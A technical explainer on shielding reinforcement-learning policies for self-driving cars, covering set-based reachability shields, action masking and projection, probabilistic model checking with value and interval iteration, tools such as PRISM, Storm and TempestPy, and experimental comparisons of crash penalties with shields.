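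The set of positions a car could reach grows quickly with time. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² will be between 11 and 19 metres further on after one second. After two seconds, it could have stopped after 14 metres or be 46 metres ahead, so the range has grown from 8 metres to 32.

In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, used this method as a shield for a policy that decides when to change lanes. The policy can change to the left, change to the right or carry on in its lane. Before each decision, the shield works through the following steps:

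1. It computes the sets of positions for the surrounding cars, assuming, for instance, that nobody reverses on a motorway.
2. It plans a trajectory of up to 2.7 seconds for each action and adds full braking at the end. The car never carries out this braking, but including it shows whether the car could still stop safely after the manoeuvre.
3. It removes every action whose trajectory touches one of the sets or ends in a position that is not safe.
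4. If no action is left, a separate cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance. The group relied on an existing proof that this controller is safe for an unlimited time.

Step 2 adds the end condition that the 2016 constraints lacked. Step 4 is a fail-safe manoeuvre, and the guarantee depends on it because a shield that only removes actions leaves no action available when all of them are unsafe.

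The group trained and tested the policy on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways, cut into scenes of about 12 seconds. In each scene they deleted one car and had the policy drive from that car's first position to its last. They tried two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier steps. Without the shield, the policies caused a collision in 1.3% and 0.8% of the test scenes and reached the goal in 95.0% and 97.1%. With the shield, they caused no collisions but reached the goal in only 87.5% (the network with memory) and 75.4%. The recorded cars could not react to the policy, so the group left out collisions that the policy did not cause, such as a recorded car hitting it from behind.

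The shield also changed what the policies learned. When the group removed it after training, the policies that had trained with it crashed in 23% and 27% of the test scenes, compared with roughly 1% for policies that had never had one. The shielded policies had never experienced a dangerous situation or its penalty, so they had not learned to avoid such situations. A shielded policy may therefore be much more dangerous than an ordinary one if its shield fails.

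The reverse order worked better. Policies that trained without the shield and then drove with it reached the goal in 87% of the scenes without causing a collision. Training with the shield took 16 times as long as training without it, because it needed a third as many steps but each step took almost 50 times as long. Training without the shield is an option only where crashes do no harm, as in a simulator.

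### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Once a check has identified the safe actions, there are three ways to make the car take one of them. Suppose the policy would otherwise accelerate at 1 m/s², but the only safe actions are braking at 2 to 8 m/s².

- Masking offers the policy only the safe range to begin with.
- Replacement discards the policy's choice and substitutes a safe action, which may be a random one or a fixed fail-safe such as full braking.
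- Projection picks the safe action closest to what the policy wanted, here braking by 2 m/s².

The motorway shield uses masking and supplies a replacement action when every action has been masked. The 2016 planner is closest to projection because it searches for the permitted trajectory that best fits the desires.

Masking is simple with a short list of actions: set the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scale up the others. For example, if the waiting car's policy gives probability 0.3 to waiting, 0.1 to edging forward and 0.6 to turning, forbidding the turn raises the first two to 0.75 and 0.25. In Q-learning, the maximum in the Bellman equation must also be taken over permitted actions only. Otherwise the value of waiting would include the reward for a forbidden turn.

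Masking requires checking every action, while replacement can work with a single action known to be safe. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at each step. It also tends to place the car at the edge of what is safe, where few safe actions may remain at the next step.

Replacement and projection also complicate learning. If the policy selects acceleration and the shield brakes instead, the reward that follows results from the braking. The algorithm can record either the action the policy selected or the one the car took, and it can subtract a penalty each time the shield intervenes.

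*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares these options on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. None of the shielded versions broke the safety limits, while the unshielded ones still did after training had converged. Replacement earned the highest average reward on the drone task. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution.

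Adding a penalty for each intervention improved the results further. Interventions are much more common than crashes, so this penalty avoids the difficulty with rare crashes. The car's safety also does not depend on setting the penalty to the right size. The group did not test driving, so the ranking of the three methods may not carry over to it.

### Safety layers in production cars

Some companies now combine a learned driver with a separate check, such as PlusAI's Guardrails layer. Waymo described another in August 2026. Its onboard validation layer checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposal breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, explained such caution in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by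 saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its competitors rely on a single network.

Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, whereas RSS is a fixed set of formulas. The layer is not fully separate from the driver, because the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, according to Waymo's post of December 2025. If the model fails to detect an object, that object might be missing from both the plan and the check. Neither post gives the limits that the layer enforces, what it assumes about other drivers or how often it intervenes, so outsiders cannot tell what it guarantees.

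All the methods in this section are limited by detection, because a rule can only use the positions and speeds that the sensors supply. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a safety proof for the whole car also needs a proven limit on sensor errors.

### Can worst-case rules forbid every useful action?

The main objection to hard constraints is that a car can hardly move if it must prepare for everything other road users might do. In dense traffic, the positions they could reach soon cover most of the road, so the car's only verified actions are to stay in its lane or stop.

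In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the motorway shield to recorded traffic at three junctions in Aachen, Germany. One rule covers distances and lane changes, and the other keeps the car out of any part of the junction that another vehicle could occupy. Once another vehicle could have reached a part of the junction, the shield treats that part as occupied from then on. The table shows the share of test scenes in which the policy reached its goal and, in brackets, the share in which it caused a collision.

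| Rules in force | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane rule only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction rule only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

The lane rule alone helped the policy reach its goal at two of the junctions, perhaps because it had fewer bad actions to try. Only the two rules together prevented all collisions, but with both in place the policy failed to reach its goal in at least 70% of the scenes. The group left out a fourth, more complex junction because the shielded car mostly stopped there and could not reach the goal. They had also removed pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings. Accounting for where those people might move would have restricted the car further.

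They blamed cautious settings for most of the failures and expected that adding more traffic rules to the shield would help. The sets of possible positions would shrink if drivers were assumed to obey traffic lights and give way when they should. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise argues that unless safety is defined tightly, standing still may be the only action that can be proved safe at a city junction.

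RSS answers the objection in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted in 2017 that driving becomes impossible if a car must allow for the extreme worst case, and noted that human drivers instead make "reasonable" assumptions about each other. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already stationary. In the example at 15 m/s, the gap would grow from 25.7 to about 39.8 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 1,200 cars an hour instead of 1,760. The group wanted regulators to choose values such as b_max, because they determine both how freely traffic moves and how often the assumptions fail.

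Other road users will eventually break even reasonable assumptions about their behavior. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) therefore checks at every step whether the observed motion still fits the model behind the safety proof. While it does, the policy may use only the actions that the proof covers. When it does not, the check detects the mismatch but cannot restore the guarantee. The proof can no longer separate safe actions from unsafe ones, so the method lifts the restriction and the policy tries to return to a situation that the model describes.

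Another reply is to accept a small, stated risk. In the left-turn example, a rule against any action that could lead to a crash allows only "wait" while the road is blocked. The example treats the turn as free of risk once the road is clear, but on a real road it always carries some. If turning on a clear road led to a crash once in a million times, the rule would forbid that turn too, and the car would wait for ever. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow the turn when the road is clear and still forbid it when the road is blocked. To apply such a limit, a shield needs a crash probability for each action instead of a yes or no, and computing that probability requires a traffic model.

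## How does model checking find the acceptable actions?

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a stated requirement holds in an MDP. Bouton and colleagues run this computation before training to find the probability of meeting the requirement for every action in every situation. The shield then restricts the policy to actions whose probability is high enough.

### Writing the requirement as a formula

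The first step is to label the states of the traffic model. A label is a statement that is either true or false in each state. The turn example has four states: road blocked, road clear, turn completed and car crashed. Its two labels are "collision", which is true only after a crash, and "goal", which is true only after a completed turn. In the 2019 study, "goal" becomes true when the car has turned left and is 20 metres from the intersection.

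Linear temporal logic, or LTL, combines labels into a requirement about a whole sequence of states. It uses "not" (¬), "and" and "or", together with four operators that refer to time:

- X a: a is true in the next state.
- F a: a is true now or at some later point.
- G a: a is true now and at every later point.
- a U b: b becomes true at some point, and a is true in every state before that.

The requirement for the left turn is

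¬collision U goal

or "no collision until the goal". The sequence blocked, blocked, clear, completed satisfies it, and the sequence blocked, crashed does not. A car that waits for ever also fails, because U requires the goal to happen eventually. The formula G ¬collision would count the endless wait as a success, so a parked car would satisfy it perfectly.

Each sequence of states either satisfies the formula or does not. A policy can produce many different sequences, so the full requirement is that the probability of satisfying the formula must be above the threshold λ, here 0.9999.

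Some requirements depend on the past. Suppose the car must stop at the line before it enters the junction. Once it is in the junction, its position and speed don't show whether it stopped. The model checker therefore builds an automaton, a machine that tracks which parts of the formula have already come true, and pairs each automaton state with each traffic state. An automaton with two states, "has stopped" and "has not stopped", doubles the size of the model. Long formulas can need enormous automata. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) reports that the computation required can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but only polynomially with the size of the MDP. "No collision until the goal" is simple enough to need no automaton.

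### Computing the best chance of success

The chance of success after an action depends on what the car does next. Bouton and colleagues use the best-case success probability P(s, a), which is the chance of reaching the goal without a crash if the car takes action a in state s and the safest actions from then on.

Value iteration computes this number for all states and actions together. It starts with 1 for the goal states and 0 for all others, and then repeats the update

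P_{k+1}(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P_k(s′, a′)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Goal states stay at 1 and crash states at 0. One pass through all the states and actions is a sweep, and after k sweeps the result is the best chance of reaching the goal within k steps.

The update has the same form as the Bellman equation for Q, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, no other rewards and no discounting. With a discount, the result would no longer be a probability.

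In the turn example, the value of turning on a clear road is 1 from the first sweep. The table shows the values when the road is blocked.

| Sweep | Wait | Edge forward | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.98995 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.9936 | 0.99195 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.99488 | 0.99355 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99 |

Only turning can reach the goal in one step, so the other two actions have a value of 0 after the first sweep. In the second sweep, waiting leads to a clear road with probability 0.2, where the best value is 1, and to a blocked road with probability 0.8, where the best value so far is 0.99. The new value of waiting is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.992. The third sweep gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.992 = 0.9936, and each further sweep closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1. Edging forward leaves the road blocked with probability 0.99995, so its value is always 0.99995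 times the best value for a blocked road from the previous sweep.

An action is acceptable if its best-case success probability is above the threshold:

Act(s) = { a : P(s, a) > λ }

With λ = 0.9999, the car may turn on a clear road, but at the blocked road it may only wait or edge forward. Lowering λ to 0.98 would also allow turning into the blocked road, and raising it to 0.99999 would rule out edging forward. The value for edging forward covers one such step followed by the safest actions, so it does not limit the risk of a trip on which the car edges forward many times.

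### Learning within the acceptable set

Training then proceeds almost as usual. Bouton and colleagues use Q-learning with a neural network and a modified ε-greedy rule:

1. If no action is acceptable, the car takes the fallback action, the one with the highest best-case success probability.
2. Otherwise, with probability ε, the car takes a random acceptable action.
3. The rest of the time, it takes the acceptable action with the highest Q.

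After training, the car follows the same rule without the random actions.

The shield removes most of the danger of exploration for the waiting car. With ε = 0.1 and no shield, a car that otherwise waits crashes about once in 3,000 decisions at a blocked road. With the shield, half the random decisions are to wait and half are to edge forward, so one decision in 20 carries a crash risk of 0.00005, and the car crashes once in 400,000 decisions. At one decision per second, the average time between crashes rises from 50 minutes to more than four and a half days.

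After the computation, the learner still chooses between waiting and edging forward. The reward no longer has to discourage turning into the blocked road, so the designer can concentrate on speed.

The fallback action may be dangerous. Suppose the car is halfway across the junction as another vehicle approaches, and the best-case success probabilities are 0.97 for accelerating and 0.95 for braking. Neither meets the 0.9999 threshold, so the car takes the safer option and accelerates, with a 3% chance of a crash even if every later action is as safe as possible.

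The learner rarely visits such states, so its Q values there are inaccurate. Bouton and colleagues point out that this does little harm, because the car ignores those values whenever it uses the fallback.

### Why stopping early can hide a danger

Value iteration gets closer to the answer with every sweep but may never reach it exactly, so the program has to stop at some point. Its estimates of the chance of success start at or below the true values and rise toward them without exceeding them. Stopping early can therefore make the shield reject an acceptable action, but not accept an unacceptable one. In the turn example, the estimate for "wait" passes 0.9999 at the 22nd sweep and the estimate for "edge forward" at the 26th.

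This protection does not extend to the fallback. After one sweep, no action at the blocked road is acceptable and "turn" has the highest value, so a shield built from those values would send the car into the blocked road. From the second sweep onwards, the fallback is to wait.

Many shields use the probability of a crash instead. Value iteration's estimates of this probability also start too low and rise, so stopping early makes the traffic look safer than it is. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the crash probability, while ordinary value iteration gives only a lower bound.

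The error can be large, for example when the car at the blocked road can only edge forward. The road never clears, and each step has a crash probability of 0.00005, so the car is certain to crash eventually. A common rule is to stop when no value has changed by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the program stops after the first sweep and reports a crash probability of 0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.000001, it runs for about 78,000 sweeps and reports 0.98.

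In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) found the same fault in two leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP where the correct probability was 0.75, both programs returned 0.7248 with the tolerance set to one in a million. That error is about 250 times the crash probability allowed in the turn example.

Interval iteration solves the problem by adding a second set of estimates that starts at 1 and never rises. The true value always lies between the lower and upper estimates, and the program stops when they are close enough. A shield can then use the lower estimate for the probability of success or the upper estimate for the probability of a crash. For the car that can only edge forward, the upper estimate stays at 1, and the lower one climbs to within 0.0001 of it after about 184,000 sweeps.

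Interval iteration needs a preparatory step when a car can stay in the same group of states for ever. If the road never cleared, for example, the upper estimate for waiting would always equal the previous estimate for the blocked road, so it would stay at 1 even though waiting alone never completes the turn. The program therefore first merges each such group into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it.

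Sound value iteration, the method that Quatmann and Katoen introduced, usually needs fewer sweeps. It splits the probability of an event, such as a crash, into the chance p that it happens within k steps and the chance that it happens later. The second part is the chance u that the outcome is still undecided after k steps, multiplied by the chance of the event from wherever the car then is. That last factor is unknown, but it can be bounded. For a fixed policy, the program computes p/(1 − u) for every undecided state, which is the share of already decided episodes that ended in the event. The smallest and largest of these ratios, m and M, give

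p + u · m ≤ probability of the event ≤ p + u · M

For the car that can only edge forward, one step gives p = 0.00005 and u = 0.99995. The only undecided state has a ratio of 0.00005/0.00005 = 1, so both bounds are 0.00005 + 0.99995 = 1, which is the correct answer after a single sweep. The gain is smaller on real models, with an average speed-up of about 20% on the benchmarks that Quatmann and Katoen tested.

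Rounding errors can also push an estimate to the wrong side of the true probability. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) wrote a version of interval iteration that rounds lower estimates down and upper estimates up, described in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the true probability always lies between the two results. Their program was about as fast as unverified ones.

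### What a detailed traffic model costs

The turn example has four states, but positions and speeds at a real junction vary continuously. Bouton and colleagues divided them into a grid with steps of 2 metres for position, 2 m/s for vehicle speeds and 1 m/s for pedestrian speeds. The learning car then has 204 possible states, the pedestrian has 145, and the other car has 793 because it can follow any of four routes. The other car and the pedestrian can also be absent, which counts as a separate state.

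The group also had to supply the probabilities. In their traffic model, the other car gives way to crossing pedestrians, gives way to other vehicles when it turns left, and otherwise follows a standard formula for keeping its distance. At each step, the model adds −1, 0 or 1 m/s² to that car's acceleration with equal probability. The pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, with similar random variation. The learning car can brake at 4 or 2 m/s², keep its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s².

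A joint model needs a state for every combination, and the numbers multiply:

| Road users in the model | States |
|---|---|
| Learning car and pedestrian | 29,580 |
| Learning car and other car | 161,772 |
| All three | about 23 million |
| All three and a second other car | about 19 billion |

Finer grids also take a lot of computation. Halving both the position step and the speed step gives each road user about four times as many states, so three road users together have about 64 times as many, or 1.5 billion in total.

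The group avoided the joint model by solving the problem separately for one other car and for one pedestrian, then allowing only the actions that were acceptable in both. If there were none, the self-driving car braked hard, which they considered always safe in their scenario. They called this shortcut suboptimal because it ignores how the other car and the pedestrian react to each other.

Treating each road user as a separate problem also weakens the guarantee. Suppose that, once in the junction, the learning car could avoid the other car only by accelerating and the pedestrian only by braking. Entering the junction would have a success probability of 1 in each problem, because each calculation uses the later actions that best avoid that one road user. The shield would therefore let the car enter, and the car would be certain to hit one of them.

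The size of the joint model may be less of an obstacle now. Kohlen and colleagues tested their program on 49 problems from a standard benchmark collection, with between 1 million and 100 million states. On a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, interval iteration finished within ten minutes on every problem. The joint model's 23 million states fall within that range, but those times do not include building the model, and the number of transitions also matters. With four actions and nine combinations of random changes for each action, the joint model would have roughly 840 million transitions.

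The number of sweeps is hard to predict. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note that value iteration without discounting can take exponentially long in the worst case. Linear programming, which solves for all the values at once as a system of inequalities, takes at most polynomial time. Value iteration was still a sensible default in their experiments, especially a variant called optimistic value iteration that also checks its answer.

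### Between the grid points

A real car is rarely exactly at a grid point, so the shield has to estimate the values between grid points. Bouton and colleagues use multilinear interpolation, which averages the values at the surrounding grid points and gives nearer points more weight.

Suppose the other car is at 5 metres and travels at 6.5 m/s, and everything else is exactly on the grid. The surrounding positions are 4 and 6 metres, and the surrounding speeds are 6 and 8 m/s. The position is halfway between its neighbours, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The speed is a quarter of the way from 6 to 8, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying them gives a weight for each combination:

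| Grid point | Weight | Success probability of accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 6 m/s | 0.375 | 1 |
| 6 m, 6 m/s | 0.375 | 0.9999 |
| 4 m, 8 m/s | 0.125 | 0.9998 |
| 6 m, 8 m/s | 0.125 | 0.9996 |

The weighted average is 0.99989, just below the threshold, so the shield blocks accelerating. When the learning car is also between grid points, the average covers 16 combinations instead of four.

Interpolation cannot reveal a danger that exists only between grid points. If accelerating were safe at 4 and 6 metres but led to a crash at 5, interpolation would still give a value of 1 at 5 metres. The group suggest making the threshold stricter to allow for such errors. If the interpolated value is at most e too high, a threshold of λ + e preserves the original limit. With λ = 0.9999, the grid must be fine enough to keep e below 0.0001, since no probability can exceed 1.

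### A limit relative to the safest action

An absolute threshold treats every situation alike, including those in which all the actions are dangerous. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their δ-shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action)

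The risk of an action is the chance of reaching an unsafe state if the car takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how strict the shield is. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at δ = 0 it allows every action. The safest action is always allowed, so this shield needs no separate fallback rule.

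The car halfway across the junction faces a 3% risk if it accelerates and a 5% risk if it brakes. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both actions, because half of 5% is less than 3%. The absolute threshold allows only the fallback, which is to accelerate.

At the blocked road, the δ-shield is the stricter of the two. Waiting has zero risk, so any positive δ rules out every action with nonzero risk, including edging forward. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ temporarily when the learner stops making progress. That would not help here, because edging forward stays forbidden until δ reaches 0, when turning into the blocked road is also allowed.

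The group also found ways to handle much larger problems. They tested the shield on robots in a simulated warehouse and on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so every dot doubles the number of states. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so they can be left out of the safety model, which reduces it from 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². Similarly, a model for avoiding taxi collisions can omit which passengers the taxi still has to collect.

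Even 10¹² states are too many to check at once, so the group considered only the next ten steps from each decision, left out ghosts too far away to matter, and treated the remaining ghosts separately. This replaced a single check with many smaller ones of about a million states each. The largest maze needed 269,426 checks, which took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

With three or four ghosts, a horizon of ten steps was too short to stop them from surrounding the player before the end of the game. A shield for a car could likewise let the car enter a situation where danger becomes unavoidable only after the horizon.

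### What current tools need from the user

PRISM and Storm are general-purpose model checkers, and the user has to describe the states, the actions, the probabilities, the labels and the property to compute. In PRISM's modelling language, which Storm also reads, the whole turn example takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module car
  // 0 = blocked, 1 = clear, 2 = completed, 3 = crashed
  s : [0..3] init 0;
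  [wait] s=0 -> 0.2:(s'=1) + 0.8:(s'=0);
  [edge] s=0 -> 0.00005:(s'=3) + 0.99995:(s'=0);
  [turn] s=0 -> 0.01:(s'=3) + 0.99:(s'=2);
  [turn] s=1 -> 1:(s'=2);
  [end]  s>1 -> 1:true;
endmodule
label "collision" = s=3;
label "goal" = s=2;
```

The query `Pmax=? [ !"collision" U "goal" ]` then computes the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal without a collision.

Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show that users can also write the model in Python. Their example, a children's board game, has 22,469 states. When they loosened Storm's precision from its default of one in a million to 0.1, the computed chance of winning fell from 0.631 to 0.582. Users who need a guarantee should also check which algorithm the program uses. PRISM, for instance, offers interval iteration as an option (*Solution methods and options*).

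Large models often contain repeated structure. Both programs can exploit this with a symbolic representation, which stores repeated parts once in a graph called a decision diagram. For the board game, Volk and colleagues reduced 44,954 transitions to a diagram with 946 nodes. The size of the reduction depends on how regular the model is.

A shield needs every acceptable action, while a model checker normally returns only the best one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, fill this gap with TempestPy, a Python library based on Storm. The user supplies four things:

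- a traffic model in PRISM's language
- a safety property, such as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps
- a threshold, such as a risk of 0.05
- a translation function that converts what the learner observes into a state of the traffic model

TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It can then mask unsafe actions before the policy chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If no action meets the risk threshold, it allows only those with the lowest risk. By default it uses algorithms with guaranteed error bounds, which matters because it works with the chance of a violation rather than the chance of success. It can also treat other road users as opponents who always make the worst possible move, which gives a worst-case guarantee instead of a probability based on typical behaviour.

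Writing the traffic model is still the hard part. Pranger and Könighofer automated model writing for a family of simple grid worlds, where the program that defines the environment can also generate the PRISM model. For other environments, including driving simulators, the user has to write both the model and the translation function. TempestPy stores every state individually because it cannot yet build shields from decision diagrams, and its developers say that this restricts it to small state spaces. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who built their shields with interval iteration, handled models ranging from 81 states to just over 100,000. The largest was roughly the size of Bouton and colleagues' model with one other car, and far smaller than their joint model.

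## How did penalties and model checking compare in experiments?

In their 2019 left-turn study, Bouton and colleagues tested both methods in the same simulator. The self-driving car faced one pedestrian, one other car, or both. The pedestrian could use any of three crossings, and the other car came from the left or right and turned or went straight. Whenever the pedestrian or the other car was absent, a new one appeared at the next step with probability 0.7.

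The group compared four policies:

- The random policy picks any acceptable action at random. It ignores the reward, so it tests the shield alone.
- The rule-based policy follows hand-written rules similar to those of the other cars in the simulator.
- The penalty-trained policy may take any action. It learned by Q-learning with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty for a crash and a small cost for each step.
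- The constrained policy learned in the same way from a similar reward, but could choose only acceptable actions, with a threshold of 0.9999.

The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash and the average number of steps to the goal, from 10,000 simulated runs per scenario.

| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |
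| Rule-based | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |
| Penalty-trained | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
| Constrained | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |

The requirement allows one crash in 10,000 runs. The penalty-trained policy had 63, 20 and 96 crashes, while the two shielded policies, one random and one trained under the constraint, had none. Since even the random policy avoided crashes, the safety came from the shield. Training made the constrained policy more than three times as fast as the random one.

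When another car was present, the constrained policy was safer but slower than the penalty-trained policy. It needed 28% more steps when there was also a pedestrian and 52% more when there was not. With only a pedestrian, it was both safer and 24% faster. The paper does not explain why. Perhaps the penalty-trained network estimated danger only roughly, so the car hesitated in some safe situations and drove on in some dangerous ones.

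The shield also worked during training. In the scenario with a car and a pedestrian, the group trained both learned policies for a million steps with the same reward: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a crash and no penalty per step. The constrained policy never crashed during this training and collected as much reward as the other policy.

### What happened when the group changed the penalty?

Bouton and colleagues varied the crash penalty from −1 to −5 and the amount deducted for each step from 0 to 0.05. A crash penalty of −1.5 gave the safest policy among those that were no slower on average than the random policy. This speed requirement was lenient, since the random policy took 87 steps in the scenario with a car and a pedestrian. With a crash penalty of −5, the car never left its starting position. No setting matched the constrained policy's combination of safety and speed.

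The group did not investigate why the car stopped moving, but the rewards suggest a cause. If an attempt to cross ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal, its expected return at a penalty of −5 is

(1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

without step costs. A car that stands still gets 0, so trying is worth less than standing still while more than one attempt in six ends in a crash. This may well be the case early in training, when the car often acts at random. At −1.5, the crash rate would have to exceed 40%. A car that has learned to stand still also gathers little experience that could change its estimate. This explanation is untested.

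The smaller penalties had the opposite problem. With a car and a pedestrian, the constrained policy took 6.31 more steps than the penalty-trained one and avoided a crash in 0.96% of runs. If each step costs c and there is no discounting, the two policies earn the same return when the size of the penalty is

r = 6.31c/0.0096 − 1

For a step cost of c = 0.01, the break-even penalty is about 5.6. At that step cost or higher, the faster policy had the higher return at every penalty in the sweep, despite its crashes. A lower step cost would lower the break-even penalty but also weaken the incentive to drive fast.

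A much larger penalty does not always stop a policy from moving. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of robots avoiding obstacles rather than of driving, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0%. But only three of the ten training runs produced a policy that kept more than 20 millimetres away from the obstacles.

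### How fair was the comparison?

The other car and the pedestrian followed the same rules, with the same random variation, in the simulator as in the shield's traffic model. The test therefore could not reveal a wrong assumption about how people drive, but it could reveal errors caused by the grid, because the simulator used continuous positions and speeds. The penalty-trained policy was trained in the same traffic, but it had to learn from experience what the shield had calculated from the model.

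The competing policies were also simple. The hand-written rules crashed in 3.62% of runs with a car and a pedestrian, which is a low standard to beat. The penalty-trained policy was a small network with three layers of 32 nodes, trained for a million steps, or roughly 45,000 runs at about 22 steps each. A policy at the limit of 1 crash in 10,000 runs would crash only four or five times in that many runs, too few to learn from reliably. The study therefore shows what a penalty achieved with modest training, on a scale far below Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres.

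The computed limit did not strictly apply in tests with both a car and a pedestrian, because the shield combined two separately computed action sets. No crashes occurred in those tests, but that does not guarantee safety. Even where the limit did apply, 10,000 runs without a crash are too few to confirm it, and the group acknowledged that more runs might produce collisions.

### Hidden cars, noisy sensors and crowded junctions

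In a follow-up study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) removed some of these weaknesses. They computed success probabilities for a joint model of the learning car, another car and a pedestrian, so the shield could account for the other car giving way to the pedestrian. For busier scenes, the shield approximated the success probability by using the lowest value among all combinations of one car and one pedestrian.

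The group also added sensor errors. Five neural networks with a memory of earlier observations estimated where other road users were and how likely it was that one was hidden from view. The group trained the networks on 3,000 simulated 40-second sequences. Their predictions often differed when a car was hidden, and the system used the spread of the predictions to represent its uncertainty.

The car had to turn left from a standstill at a T-junction in five scenarios:

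- **Noisy sensors.** One car approaches. Measurements of its position and speed have typical errors of 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s, and the sensors sometimes miss it or report a car that isn't there.
- **Hidden car.** The sensors are equally noisy, and an obstacle hides the approaching car at the start.
- **Car and pedestrian.** The sensors are perfect, and the other car gives way to the pedestrian.
- **Car turning left.** The sensors are perfect, and the other car should give way once the learning car enters the junction.
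- **Crowded junction.** Cars and pedestrians keep arriving, with noisy sensors and obstacles at the roadside.

The group compared a rule-based policy with and without the position estimates, the same rules with a shield, a penalty-trained policy and the constrained policy. Neither shielded policy had a collision in 10,000 simulations.

The position estimates alone reduced the rule-based policy's crashes when the sensors were noisy or the other car was hidden. The penalty-trained policy had the same estimates but still crashed more often than the rule-based policy in the noisy scenario. It also crashed the most in both scenarios with perfect sensors, where it crossed the fastest.

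In the first four scenarios, the policies took broadly similar times to cross, so the learned policies had little advantage over hand-written rules with a shield. At the crowded junction, the learned policies were about twice as fast as the rule-based ones. The constrained policy was much safer there than the penalty-trained one and about as fast.

The penalty-trained policy again had a weak design. Its crash penalty was −1, smaller than the −1.5 that worked best in the first study, and the group did not report a new sweep of penalty values. The model checker computed its probabilities for a car with exact data on everyone's position, so its guarantee does not cover the results with noisy sensors, although those results are encouraging.

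In a later comparison outside driving, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested a shield based on interval iteration against two stronger competitors, the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep the average cost within a limit at each update. The shielded policy stayed within its safety limit throughout training and testing, and earned clearly more reward than both competitors in all the test problems. Both competitors appeared to learn the limit, but neither optimised the reward in every problem.

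### Can a learned shield do better than a penalty?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compared reward penalties, Lagrangian training and shielding in LogiCity, a simplified city on a grid. The learner starts at a fixed cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. Half of the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. Entering a pedestrian's cell is a violation and ends the episode.

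The large map also has a forbidden military zone, so the only safe route is a long detour. The smaller map simulates a form of inertia by making the learner repeat its last action with probability 0.3, so it may fail to stop or turn in time.

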